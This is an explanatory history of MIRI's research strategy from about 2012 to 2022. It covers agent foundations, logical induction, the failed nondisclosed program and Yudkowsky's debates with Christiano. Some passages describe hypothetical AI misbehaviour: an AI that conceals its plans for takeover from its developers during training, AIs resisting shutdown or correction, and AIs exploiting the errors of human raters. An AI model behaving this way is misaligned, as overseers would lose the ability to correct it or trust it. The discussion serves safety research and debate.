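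Yudkowsky's predictions about what other people would do were less accurate. Steinhardt described programs that inferred a driver's goals by watching the person drive, and he expected companies to work on harder versions of the problem because they needed AIs that did what customers wanted. Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem. Steinhardt knew of nobody, and Yudkowsky said he expected the same to be true in 30 years. Within ten years, large companies had whole teams working on it.

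He also thought an AI that answered questions and had no goals of its own would take about 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. Amodei and Steinhardt had found such a system much more plausible. Systems that answer questions in fluent English arrived within a decade, though people still argue about whether they have goals.

Karnofsky agreed that people would eventually have to solve the philosophical problems, but he wanted to wait for better tools. He thought the right place to work on these problems was "the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky thought that people who relied on human supervision without understanding the basic problem would end up with an AI that manipulated them. Both concerns were reasonable. Researchers have since learned a great deal from working systems, but companies have released those systems before anyone solved the basic problem.

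### Trusting a successor

MIRI's new subject, which came to be called agent foundations, is the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner embedded in the world would reason, decide and trust its successors. Yudkowsky's interest in trust came from the idea of a seed AI, which may rewrite itself thousands of times. For illustration, if each rewrite had a 0.1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of the goals surviving would be about 37% after 1,000 rewrites (0.999^1000) and below 1% after 5,000. He therefore wanted the reasoning behind each rewrite to be almost as reliable as a mathematical proof.

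In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, a colleague at MIRI, described an obstacle to this. They considered an AI that takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. (T might be ordinary arithmetic with some facts about the world added.) The AI wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will think of things the AI cannot. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in T that each action is safe.

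To approve the successor, the AI has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", and it must be able to prove that step inside T. The AI relies on T for all its own decisions, but a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 shows why it can't safely add this step. If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true" for some statement P, then T also proves P. So if T could prove the step for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

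The argument takes any statement P and assumes that T can prove "if T proves P, then P":

1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P". This is a standard method for making a sentence refer to itself.
2. Suppose that T proves L. Then T also proves what L says, which is "if T proves L, then P".
3. If T proves L, T can also prove that it does so, because checking a proof is a routine calculation.
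4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, T proves P. So if T proves L, then T proves P, and T can carry out this reasoning for itself.
5. By the assumption, if T proves P, then P is true. So T can prove "if T proves L, then P".
6. That is exactly what L says, so T has now proved L.
7. T can therefore also prove that it proves L. Combined with step 5, this gives a proof of P.

The argument works for any statement P. If T assumes that every statement it can prove is true, then it can prove "1 = 0" or "it is safe to destroy the world". An AI that used such a system could justify any action.

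One workaround is for the successor to use a slightly weaker system, which the first AI's system can prove trustworthy. But the successor then needs an even weaker system for its own successor, so the AI loses some of its ability to prove things each time it rewrites itself. Another approach is to use probabilities instead of certainty. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, developed a version of this approach at a MIRI workshop in November 2012 and was still extending it when Karnofsky asked about him a year later.

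The obstacle is a real mathematical result, and it shows how hard it is to define even a simple kind of trust precisely. It applies directly only to an AI that decides what to do by proving theorems. At the October meeting, Steinhardt said he disagreed that this kind of self-reference was widely recognized as an important problem in AI. Today's AIs help develop their successors, so when to trust a successor has become a practical question, but developers answer it with tests and monitoring rather than proofs.

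### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result in this field came in September 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published a paper on logical induction. They wanted to know how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove or disprove. Ordinary probability theory does not help much, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Under that assumption, anyone who knows the definition of pi would be certain of even its distant digits.

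The paper treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A reasoner meets the paper's standard if no trader who calculates reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the reasoner keeps paying 30 cents for shares that each pay $1 if a particular distant digit of pi is 7. As far as anyone can tell, about a tenth of the digits are 7. A trader who keeps selling these shares will therefore pay out about 10 cents per share on average and make 20 cents. The trader's profit has no limit, so the reasoner fails the standard. To pass, it has to bring its price close to 10 cents in the long run.

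Garrabrant and his colleagues described a program and proved that it meets this standard. The program learns patterns in mathematics long before it can prove them. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own probabilities and broadly trusts its future judgments. Because this trust does not require certainty, the program avoids part of the difficulty with Löb's theorem. Many researchers outside MIRI admired the result.

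The paper left most of the practical work undone. Its program is far too slow to use, and it guarantees that the probabilities become good eventually, but not how soon. The theory covers what to believe, not which action to choose or how to give an AI a goal. It also has no direct connection to neural networks, which were then quickly becoming the leading approach to AI.

### A critic becomes a funder

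By January 2014 Karnofsky considered large-scale dangers a serious cause for donors. In a conversation with MIRI's leaders, he said he was interested in "global catastrophic risks" and saw no need to treat dangers that might end humanity separately (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014, *Conversation on existential risk*). That year his project at GiveWell for finding new causes became Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

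In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that the risks of advanced AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy. He estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years. In September he published an essay on three issues he had changed his mind about, including the importance of AI risk.

Karnofsky had already found a similar estimate from Tallinn reasonable in 2011. Since then, neural networks had improved rapidly, Nick Bostrom had published his book *Superintelligence*, and well-known AI researchers had discussed the dangers at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which Open Philanthropy staff attended. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the institute's arguments lacked impressive supporters, but concern about the dangers of AI now had such supporters.

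He had changed his mind about the problem but still doubted MIRI's solution. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and published strong reservations alongside the grant. Its technical advisers thought MIRI had made fairly little progress on agent foundations, and that the work had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy could support. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it was unsure of this judgment, and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the problem when few others did.

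The next grant was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years from 2017. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical overall, but an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed the work on logical induction very favorably. Open Philanthropy was also funding more groups with other approaches, so supporting MIRI was less likely to look like an endorsement of one view. It gave MIRI more than $2 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

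### Critics, donors and friends

MIRI's leaders explained the turn to mathematics within months of making it, so their reasons are well documented. Muehlhauser gave a strategic reason, that nobody else would do the technical work, and a partly social one, that mathematics appeals to clever people and academics. The second reason was sensible for an institute short of researchers, but it could have led MIRI to choose problems that mathematicians enjoy over problems that matter for safety.

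In 2012 Karnofsky offered to try to raise money for the institute if it persuaded him, but it then moved further toward the kind of theory he distrusted, so a wish to please him does not explain the change. The new strategy was closer to what Tallinn wanted. In 2011 Tallinn had told Karnofsky that tools for making AI safer were clearly more valuable than awareness of the danger, and that the institute seemed to have enough money for what it was already doing. Tallinn was or became one of its largest donors. There is no sign that he asked for the change, but MIRI had little reason to fear losing his support over it.

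Others with much the same information chose differently. In the discussion of *AI Risk and Opportunity*, one researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute thought a Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time and wanted to explore several alternatives, including AIs that only answer questions. He recalled that his colleagues' estimates, multiplied together, gave a risk of about 10% to 20%. Amodei and Steinhardt favored working with machine learning. MIRI's choice therefore probably owed more to Yudkowsky's long-held view that safety had to be part of the design from the start than to anything that happened in 2012 or 2013.

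Karnofsky's own change of mind is better supported by outside events. Neural networks were visibly improving, and many AI researchers with no ties to MIRI became more concerned in the same years. But he also belonged to a small circle. Tuna and Amodei had read a draft of his 2012 essay, Amodei and Christiano later became technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 to work for GiveWell. These people did not independently come to see AI as an important cause. Their continuing doubts about agent foundations are more informative, because friendship and a shared cause gave them reason to be generous to MIRI.

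## The confidential research program and its failure, 2017 to 2020

By about 2016, MIRI's leaders had changed their minds about the kind of AI that its mathematical work on trust and probability was for. They had set aside the sovereign AI described in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper and hoped instead for a task AI, which would do one limited job and leave the long-term future to people.

The job still had to be what Yudkowsky called a pivotal act, an action large enough to end the danger from other AI projects for a long time. In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Jessica Taylor, who did research at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled candidates that included melting all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and uploading a person, which means copying a human mind into a computer. When Taylor suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, a colleague answered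 that the act had to be much bigger "to fix the game board".

MIRI did not announce the change when it happened. One participant in the discussion tentatively dated it to around 2016. Another posted an AI-generated search of the archives, which traced the idea to a web page that Yudkowsky created in June 2015. Even if that date is right, MIRI may have adopted the idea as a plan later.

### Why a limited job looked easier

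A sovereign AI needs the right goals before anyone switches it on, because people may be unable to correct it afterwards. A task AI can work with a much poorer understanding of human values. If its job is to design a machine, it has to produce a working design without causing a disaster along the way, but it doesn't have to know what a good future looks like. Aiming for a task AI brought MIRI a little closer to Karnofsky, who had wanted AIs that people direct, although a task AI would still make and carry out its own plans.

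MIRI set out the reasoning publicly in December 2017, in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017). It started from a good future and worked backwards:

1. Humanity needs a long, stable period in which to decide what future it wants, because anyone who settles the question in a hurry will probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. Before that, somebody has to end the "acute risk period", in which AGI could cause a catastrophe at any time.
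3. The likeliest way to end it is with a new technology, which people develop with the help of a task AI.
4. The task AI should have only the abilities that the job requires, because every extra ability makes alignment harder.
5. Its developers need a big enough lead over their rivals to spend a lot of time on safety. They also need good security, trustworthy leaders and a commitment to the common good.
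6. They have to understand how each part of the AI solves problems, so they must choose an understandable kind of AI from the start.

MIRI worked on the last step. It did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions in the fifth.

Each step was plausible, but the plan needed all of them to work. If each of the last four had a 60% chance of working once the steps before it had, the chance of all four working would be about 13%. MIRI presented the plan as the most likely route to a good outcome, which could be true even if the plan would probably fail.

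Wei Dai also objected that if an AI melted every GPU, people would start building new ones the next day and the race would resume. He noted that melting GPUs was only a stand-in for an act Yudkowsky kept secret, but he thought the real act had similar problems. This is a strong objection to any brief intervention. To have a lasting effect, a pivotal act has to keep people from rebuilding, which gives whoever controls the AI power over everyone else for as long as that takes. The participant who dated the change to 2016 recalled a partial answer, which was that a team, probably of uploaded people, would use the time to solve the full problem of Friendly AI.

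### Building the AI or advising its builders

In 2011 Yudkowsky said that the "someone" who had to build Friendly AI was "us". By 2017 MIRI had a more modest official aim, which was to share what it learned with leading or up-and-coming developers, with whom it was generally on good terms. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that he hoped to pass on MIRI's understanding "to those who will need it" before anyone built AGI.

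People who knew MIRI still disagree about whether it also meant to build the AI itself. Habryka thinks the talk of pivotal acts was mainly advice to AI developers. Yudkowsky had published his writing on the subject online, where any developer could read it. Habryka sees a huge difference between trying to take over the world and advising people who will build a powerful AI anyway on how to use it.

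Taylor found MIRI's own role much less clear, partly because of its secrecy. She remembered colleagues expecting such a large jump in AI ability that even a deliberately limited and inefficient AI could outdo all its competitors. If so, a small team could carry out the plan. In *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she wrote that MIRI's leaders had seemed to encourage her to think that safety-minded projects, "including MIRI", would have to compete with AI companies that nobody could reason with.

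Soares, replying to an earlier account of hers, said that when he talked about what "we" must do, he had meant humanity rather than MIRI. He had regularly urged all AGI teams to think about how they could use their technology to end the period of danger. His favorite concrete idea was for a limited science and engineering AI to design nanotechnology that could upload a person, though he said he was not very confident in it.

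Wei Dai guesses that intentions differed among MIRI's staff. He thinks Yudkowsky was the most eager to take part in building a world-altering AI and also had the most influence.

The public documents support Habryka's view of MIRI's official position. But MIRI was looking for a replacement for the methods that every leading developer used, and those methods were working very well for them. If the developers refused to switch, somebody else would have had to build the AI, and MIRI was an obvious candidate. Habryka himself conceded that the confidential research may have been an attempt to "maybe just build an aligned AI system".

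### Shorter timelines and a new kind of research

MIRI's research changed in early 2017. According to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff now expected AGI sooner than before. They had noticed that AI was attracting more money and talented people, that researchers were more willing to discuss AGI, and that the groups trying to build it were closer to making a profit. They were also impressed by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the best human Go players without needing a great new idea, using fairly general methods and a lot of computing power.

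AlphaGo was the best evidence of the four developments because it suggested that AGI was easier to build than MIRI had thought. The other three showed that people would try harder to build it. MIRI's researchers gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, a change that has held up well. On average, they still thought there was a medium-to-high chance that it would take longer.

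MIRI also concluded that AGI was now more likely to resemble the machine learning systems of the time. Even so, its biggest new project moved away from those systems, although MIRI had planned in 2016 to start a research agenda on them.

Developers train nearly all modern AI by gradient descent. They start with a network of adjustable numbers. They measure how wrong its answers are, nudge each number in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat these two steps a vast number of times. The finished network may work extremely well, but nobody designed what goes on inside it.

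Soares feared that such a system might pursue something different from what its makers had trained it for. He compared this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. He thought AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made the systems of the time much more robust. MIRI therefore wanted "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that people could understand and direct from the beginning. These foundations would have to be about as widely applicable as gradient descent, but wouldn't need to be as fast or easy to use.

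The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, who had begun an early version of the work about three years earlier. They also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and they planned to turn some difficult alignment problems into software experiments.

MIRI did not plan to publish the technical details soon, and the public knows little more than these aims. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language in which every piece of a program has a "type", a description of what it takes in and gives back. The computer rejects a program if its pieces do not fit together. Soares said one question the research might help with was whether there is a reliable way to limit how much optimization happens inside an AI. Such a limit would be very useful for keeping a task AI to its task.

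Soares called the purpose of this research "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. As a child he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By age 20 he could think clearly about infinity because he had learned better concepts worked out by later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor. He believed that everyone, including himself, was still confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal.

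Many sciences have progressed this way, but such progress is hard to measure while it is happening. Researchers can feel steadily less confused and still be no closer to a safe AI. Soares acknowledged that, for the time being, people would have to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments, with little help from demonstrations.

The new work made it easier for MIRI to grow, because good programmers could now help speed up its research, which previously only an unusual kind of mathematician could do. At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten researchers in two years, most of them software engineers, and it nearly succeeded. Its spending rose from $1.73 million in 2016 to about $6 million in 2019.

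### Nondisclosed by default

In April 2017 MIRI planned to keep its exploratory research private until at least late that year, and to review the arrangement in the fall. By November 2018 most results were "nondisclosed by default", meaning they stayed inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because publication would have a specific safety benefit.

Soares's most important argument was that nobody can tell in advance where a basic idea will lead. The first of his two examples from mathematics was interval arithmetic, in which a computer keeps track of the range a number might lie in. If a number is between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root is between about 1.97 and 2.03. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so if MIRI's ideas were like it, MIRI should publish them as widely as possible.

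Soares's other example was probability theory, which cannot recognize a cat in a photograph but helped people discover the methods that can. If MIRI's ideas were similarly useful, other people might use them to build dangerous AI sooner. He did not know which comparison was right and thought it might take years to find out.

He also wanted researchers to think more freely. Some of them, including Soares, had noticed that they avoided ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered. Their discussions ranged more widely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new rule they could tell colleagues about an idea first and consider its dangers later. They would also save the time spent explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders, few of whom had found a use for MIRI's earlier results anyway.

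These reasons conflict somewhat. Soares was in a hurry because AGI might be close, but he admitted that if it was, there was less danger of helping other developers, since they would have little time to use MIRI's ideas. He answered that MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if there was very little. That is reasonable, but his argument about danger is still strongest if AGI was far off, when there was less reason to hurry.

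Soares acknowledged that confidentiality would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, get advice from other scientists, help people elsewhere working on the same problems, and show donors that its work deserved support. He hoped to offset some of the difficulty in recruiting, but expected MIRI to bear most of the other disadvantages in full.

The loss of outside checking was probably the most serious drawback of confidentiality. In the same post, Soares said he had found a solution to the original version of MIRI's problem about trusting a successor. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", because he was not spending much time on papers. Outsiders who had followed the problem for five years learned that MIRI had an answer but not what it was. MIRI's earlier work on logical induction had impressed outsiders because they could read the proof.

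MIRI kept publishing some of its work on agent foundations, but warned that these papers were not representative of its research as a whole. Donors kept giving despite Soares's fear that they would turn away, and MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020. This funding is weak evidence of the private work's quality, because most donors could not examine it.

### Jessica Taylor's account

Taylor (2021) described the secrecy from the inside in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She left in 2017, so her account covers the start of the secrecy but not the formal rule of 2018. She had chosen MIRI over a job at Google, and wrote that she did some of her best research at MIRI.

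Taylor wrote that many of her colleagues began working on secret projects, and that she learned almost nothing about them. Managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, researchers were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could put them in touch with anyone doing similar work.

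She also disagreed with MIRI's leaders about how soon AGI would arrive, and said that people tried hard to change her mind. When she wanted to write a blog post estimating the date, they discouraged her, saying that discussing it openly might bring AGI closer. Someone in the wider community told her that if she doubted AGI would come soon, she must think she was better at judging such questions than Yudkowsky. In her later post, she added that the information she needed to judge whether the secrecy was necessary was also secret.

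Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. But he recognized some of the conversations and felt that she had misunderstood him, which he said had happened regularly before she left. He did not dispute her description of the rules. One reader thought it was "nuts" for an organization to keep secrets from its own researchers. Another found the rules reasonable for any group that really had something to hide. Taylor answered that some secrecy between colleagues could make sense, but that this rule hid only who had a secret project, and knowing that would not help anyone build an AI.

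Taylor had a psychotic break in October 2017 and believes that the environment at MIRI contributed to it. She had spent over a year among people who encouraged her to take seriously that a blog post could help destroy the world. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, put much more weight on the influence of a circle of MIRI's critics that she belonged to. Taylor rejected that explanation. Outsiders cannot determine what caused the break, but her description of the rules does not depend on the cause.

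Her account is personal, and she wrote it four years later, after a painful departure. But it challenges part of the official case for secrecy. Soares argued that keeping research from outsiders would let colleagues share ideas freely with each other. If researchers could not ask what their colleagues were working on, they lost much of that benefit and a chance to find each other's mistakes. MIRI may have relaxed the internal rules by 2018.

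Secrecy also made it easy to form exaggerated ideas. Taylor got the impression from one conversation that MIRI already knew of a working design for AGI. Another participant in the discussion doubted that anyone had meant this, and nothing MIRI has done since suggests it had one.

### "Largely failed"

At the end of 2019, MIRI still reported steady progress, although it was disappointed by the concrete results. It gave up a year later, when Soares wrote in its December 2020 strategy update (MIRI, 2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus of their work.

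Soares was unsure why the program had failed and named three possible reasons: he and his colleagues had carried it out badly, the problem was very hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. If they had carried it out badly, a better team could try again, but if the theory was wrong, trying again would waste time. If the problem is very hard, other people's attempts to solve it may also fail, and MIRI was already pessimistic about most of those.

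He and several others still had some hope for the theory. They stopped largely because the work was going too slowly. Soares thought alignment research had to succeed before someone built AGI. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of succeeding eventually but only a 3% chance of succeeding in time. A new project with a 5% chance of succeeding in time is a better choice, even if it would probably never work with unlimited time. So MIRI could sensibly abandon the research without having shown that the idea behind it was wrong.

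The argument holds only if there is something better to do, and MIRI had not found it yet. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old research, and others began new experiments. The leadership started looking for another plan. In a short notice, MIRI told newsletter readers that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back.

The pandemic may have hastened the decision to end the 2017 program. In March 2020 many of the researchers moved out of Berkeley and lived together in quieter places. MIRI found that they got faster feedback there, ran more experiments on the most important questions, and changed direction more often. It gave the end of the program as the biggest example.

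MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, over four times as much as in 2016. This figure does not measure the cost of the failed research, because it covers only one year of a program that lasted nearly four and includes the whole organization's spending, such as other research and moving people during the pandemic.

In 2025 a member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, described a large research push that had produced "(essentially) nothing" but was still "absolutely the right bet". The idea was speculative, but the speaker thought it had a chance of being amazing. The speaker dated the push to 2020 and 2021, later than MIRI's own dates for this program, but probably meant the same work or its last stages.

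A bet can be good and still lose, so to judge this one an outsider would need to know what the researchers thought their chances were at the start and what they had achieved halfway through. When a reader asked for a list of MIRI's projects and their costs, the same employee said that MIRI prefers to stay flexible and does not try to justify every project in detail. That may suit donors who already trust MIRI, but it gives other people no way to check whether the bet was a good one.

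### A decision that outsiders cannot check

MIRI wrote down its reasons for starting the program and for stopping it. The move to a task AI is less well documented, because the main public explanation came a year or more later. That move also seems to have been a response to argument, since a limited job requires less of an AI than running the future, and nobody has pointed to a donor or a new leader who asked for it.

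MIRI started the program partly because AlphaGo was evidence that AGI might come sooner, which gave it a reason to hurry, and partly because it had more money. Soares explained that the drawbacks of the privacy rule had kept MIRI from adopting it years earlier, and that the rule had become workable partly because funding was less of a constraint. In 2017 MIRI received a single donation of $1.01 million and the first $1.25 million of its new grant from Open Philanthropy. With less money, MIRI would have had to publish more and hire fewer engineers, whatever its leaders thought about AlphaGo.

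Other groups had also seen AlphaGo, and the public evidence about timelines persuaded many people. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in early 2017, Taylor heard someone joke about a "short timelines bug" that was going around. But the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind kept working with machine learning, and nobody else seems to have responded by trying to replace gradient descent. MIRI's choice of research followed mainly from its older belief that AI has to be understandable from the start, which few of the others shared to the same degree.

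Of all MIRI's changes of strategy, the decision to stop this program was most clearly a response to its own research going badly. Soares had led MIRI since 2015, donors were generous, and no outside critic had seen enough of the work to attack it. MIRI could have reported steady progress for another year or two, and hardly anyone could have contradicted it. Instead it admitted failure, parted with some of its staff, and put off fundraising that winter until it had a new plan to offer.

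The program's failure is also very hard to learn from. No other group had the same information, so nobody can compare how others would have responded to it. Soares deserves credit for being honest about the three possible explanations, but without the code and notes, another team cannot tell whether to try the idea again with better engineers or abandon it.

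## From a failed program to public pessimism, 2020 to 2022

Two years after MIRI gave up its confidential research program, its leaders were still looking for another plan. In the meantime, according to MIRI, they continued some of the old research on a small scale, kept the agent foundations team the same size, and helped set up a shared office for other safety groups. They also argued at length with other researchers and published much of their thinking.

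They thought everyone else would probably fail too. That is a much bigger claim than admitting that one program had failed, and it needs separate support.

### The conversations of late 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky began a series of long online conversations with more hopeful researchers, including Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, who now ran his own small research group. MIRI started publishing the logs in November.

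In one discussion, someone asked Yudkowsky what he would have everyone work on if he could decide. He said he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He hoped for what he called a miracle, a surprise that proved his picture of the situation wrong in a helpful way, and he wanted people to be ready to use it. One way to prepare, he said, would be to assemble a trustworthy team that could run large machine learning experiments without publishing them, but he wasn't sure how to do that.

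He thought researchers in the rest of the field picked projects that they knew would succeed and lead to a paper, which ruled out the important problems from the start. He made partial exceptions for Christiano and for Chris Olah, who studied what goes on inside neural networks. He thought Christiano's basic ideas were all wrong but at least worth having. He expected Olah's methods to find interesting patterns but not to show whether an AI was plotting to kill people, which was what people needed to know.

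Jaan Tallinn, who commented on the logs, asked how an AI would become dangerous during training. Yudkowsky described a likely sequence. At first the AI works out that it could get more of what it wants by taking over, but sees no reason to hide this. Its developers notice the plotting and try to train it away. Later the AI realizes that the developers react to what they see, so it stops showing them anything alarming. They conclude that the training worked, but they cannot tell this AI from one that has really improved.

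Yudkowsky thought the open plotting would probably come first, so developers might well get a warning, but he did not expect them to make good use of it. He had little hope for governments either, since Congress had not prepared seriously for a worse pandemic even after Covid-19 killed 600,000 Americans.

### "Death with dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard to. He argued that since survival was unattainable, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

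He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. Each doubling of the odds earns one "bit". A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 0.2% earns one bit, and so does a project that raises it from 50% to about 67%. The second does far more good on average, so the measure is a poor way to compare projects that start from different odds. But it can encourage people who face very long odds, because their contributions add up. Ten doublings would take the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 51%.

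The idea was also meant to protect people from wishful thinking. Some people reasoned that if a certain fact was true, everyone was doomed, so they might as well assume it was false. Yudkowsky objected that people who do this once keep doing it. For example, if a plan needs three independent pieces of luck, each with a one in five chance, the chance of getting all three is less than 1%. He wanted people to plan for the world they expected and be ready to benefit from any luck.

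Readers were not sure how seriously to take the post's April 1 date. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) still calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fools' joke. Near the end of the post, Yudkowsky says he wants to leave an easy way out for people who might panic. An imaginary reader then asks whether it is all a joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", then tells the reader to decide by working out what is true.

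A colleague at MIRI explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, that only the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes. Yudkowsky's pessimism was sincere, but MIRI had not adopted "death with dignity" as a strategy or given up on reducing the danger. Some readers had concluded that MIRI no longer had a coherent strategy. They had misread the post, but their conclusion was nearly right, because MIRI still had no main plan.

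Several people who shared some of Yudkowsky's fears disliked his framing. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* was willing to assume that humanity was very likely doomed and should maximize its log odds of survival, but called the framing depressing and demotivating. In card games, "outs" are the few cards that could still win the game for a losing player. Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* disputed the odds themselves, arguing that things could still go many different ways and that luck might be enough, so extra effort was especially valuable.

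### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky gave his full reasons that June in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of 43 points that he himself called poorly organized. Most of them support one of four premises:

1. AGI is near, and the time left for solving alignment is short.
2. The first attempt to align an AI that is powerful enough to kill everyone has to work.
3. Current methods do not address the core difficulties.
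4. Nobody knows of a better plan.

If all four are true, the first such AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky would have accepted an AI that carried out a pivotal act with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible in principle, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that really work.

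His argument about time depended on the spread of computing power and knowledge. He guessed that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. If the leading developers held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

The second premise is hard to dispute, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone. Researchers can safely make mistakes with weaker AIs, but their methods then have to work in conditions where nobody has been able to test them.

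The dispute is mainly about whether current methods can do that. Yudkowsky repeated his 2013 point that good behavior in tests does not show that an AI has the right goal. He added that people make systematic mistakes when they judge an AI's answers, so an AI that learns to please them learns to exploit those mistakes.

Yudkowsky now rejected both of the designs MIRI had once hoped for. A sovereign AI would need to get human values right, and he thought they were too complicated to teach at the first attempt. A task AI would have to let people correct it or switch it off, but an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve the goal if it has been switched off. He compared training such an AI to teaching "222 + 222 = 555" to a system that has mastered arithmetic. The system might learn the exception, but the exception would probably break down on new problems. MIRI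 had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause its own shutdown.

Yudkowsky wrote that there was no better plan, and that a world that was going to survive would have had a written plan decades earlier. He thought another billion dollars for AI safety would mostly produce noise.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered within weeks. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agreed that powerful AIs had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, that such AIs might come soon, and that no existing plan was very likely to work without a lot of revision. He also agreed that people should not plan around convenient assumptions.

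But his estimate of the danger was much lower. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he had put the risk at about 10%, or somewhat more if AI came soon. He thought that a well-prepared field might cut it to 5%, and that one extra person could easily do a thousandth of that work. This would reduce the risk by 1 in 20,000, which he considered well worth the effort.

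His most important objection was about learning from experience. He accepted that the first critical attempt had to work, but thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that people could learn nothing about alignment beforehand. He argued that researchers could build small models of alignment failures and experiment on them. Developers would also keep training their AIs as capabilities grew gradually, so an alignment method would have to keep working through many small increases in capability rather than one huge one. He expected AIs to be helping with alignment research long before they could overpower people.

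Yudkowsky had partly answered this in *AGI Ruin*. An AI may behave differently once it has a real chance to take over, and experiments with weaker AIs can only imitate that situation. Small steps are also less reassuring if the AI learns to hide its intentions during one of them. Christiano thought researchers could study this kind of deception in advance. In his view, everyone would die if they failed to solve it, but solving it would let them study the problems that came after it.

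Christiano's objection is a strong reason to doubt that failure is nearly certain, but substantial danger remains. He himself pointed out that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late.

He also thought the search for a pivotal act was misguided. A developer powerful enough to destroy or restrict the world's computers could also dictate to every government, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Winning the same restrictions through ordinary politics would be historically unusual, but he thought it was much more likely than Yudkowsky thought human survival was overall. This was a strong argument for trying politics, and MIRI began to do so the following year.

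### How much one failure should count

Christiano also argued that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on his own experience. He wrote that society had spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI probably could not solve most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concluded that MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that accepts correction was little evidence that nobody could build one.

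A small calculation with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that nobody can solve alignment in time. If nobody can, the team is certain to fail. If somebody can, the team may still fail, with probability f. After hearing that the team has failed, the chance that nobody can solve alignment in time is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × f) = 1 ÷ (1 + f).

| Chance that the team fails even if alignment is solvable in time | Chance, after it fails, that nobody can solve alignment in time |
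|---|---|
| 80% | about 56% |
| 30% | about 77% |
| 5% | about 95% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a team's failure is strong evidence that a problem is unsolvable only if the team would very likely have solved a solvable one. MIRI's program was a long shot, so the 80% row is much closer to its situation than the 5% row. On these assumptions, someone who was undecided before the failure should have become only slightly more pessimistic.

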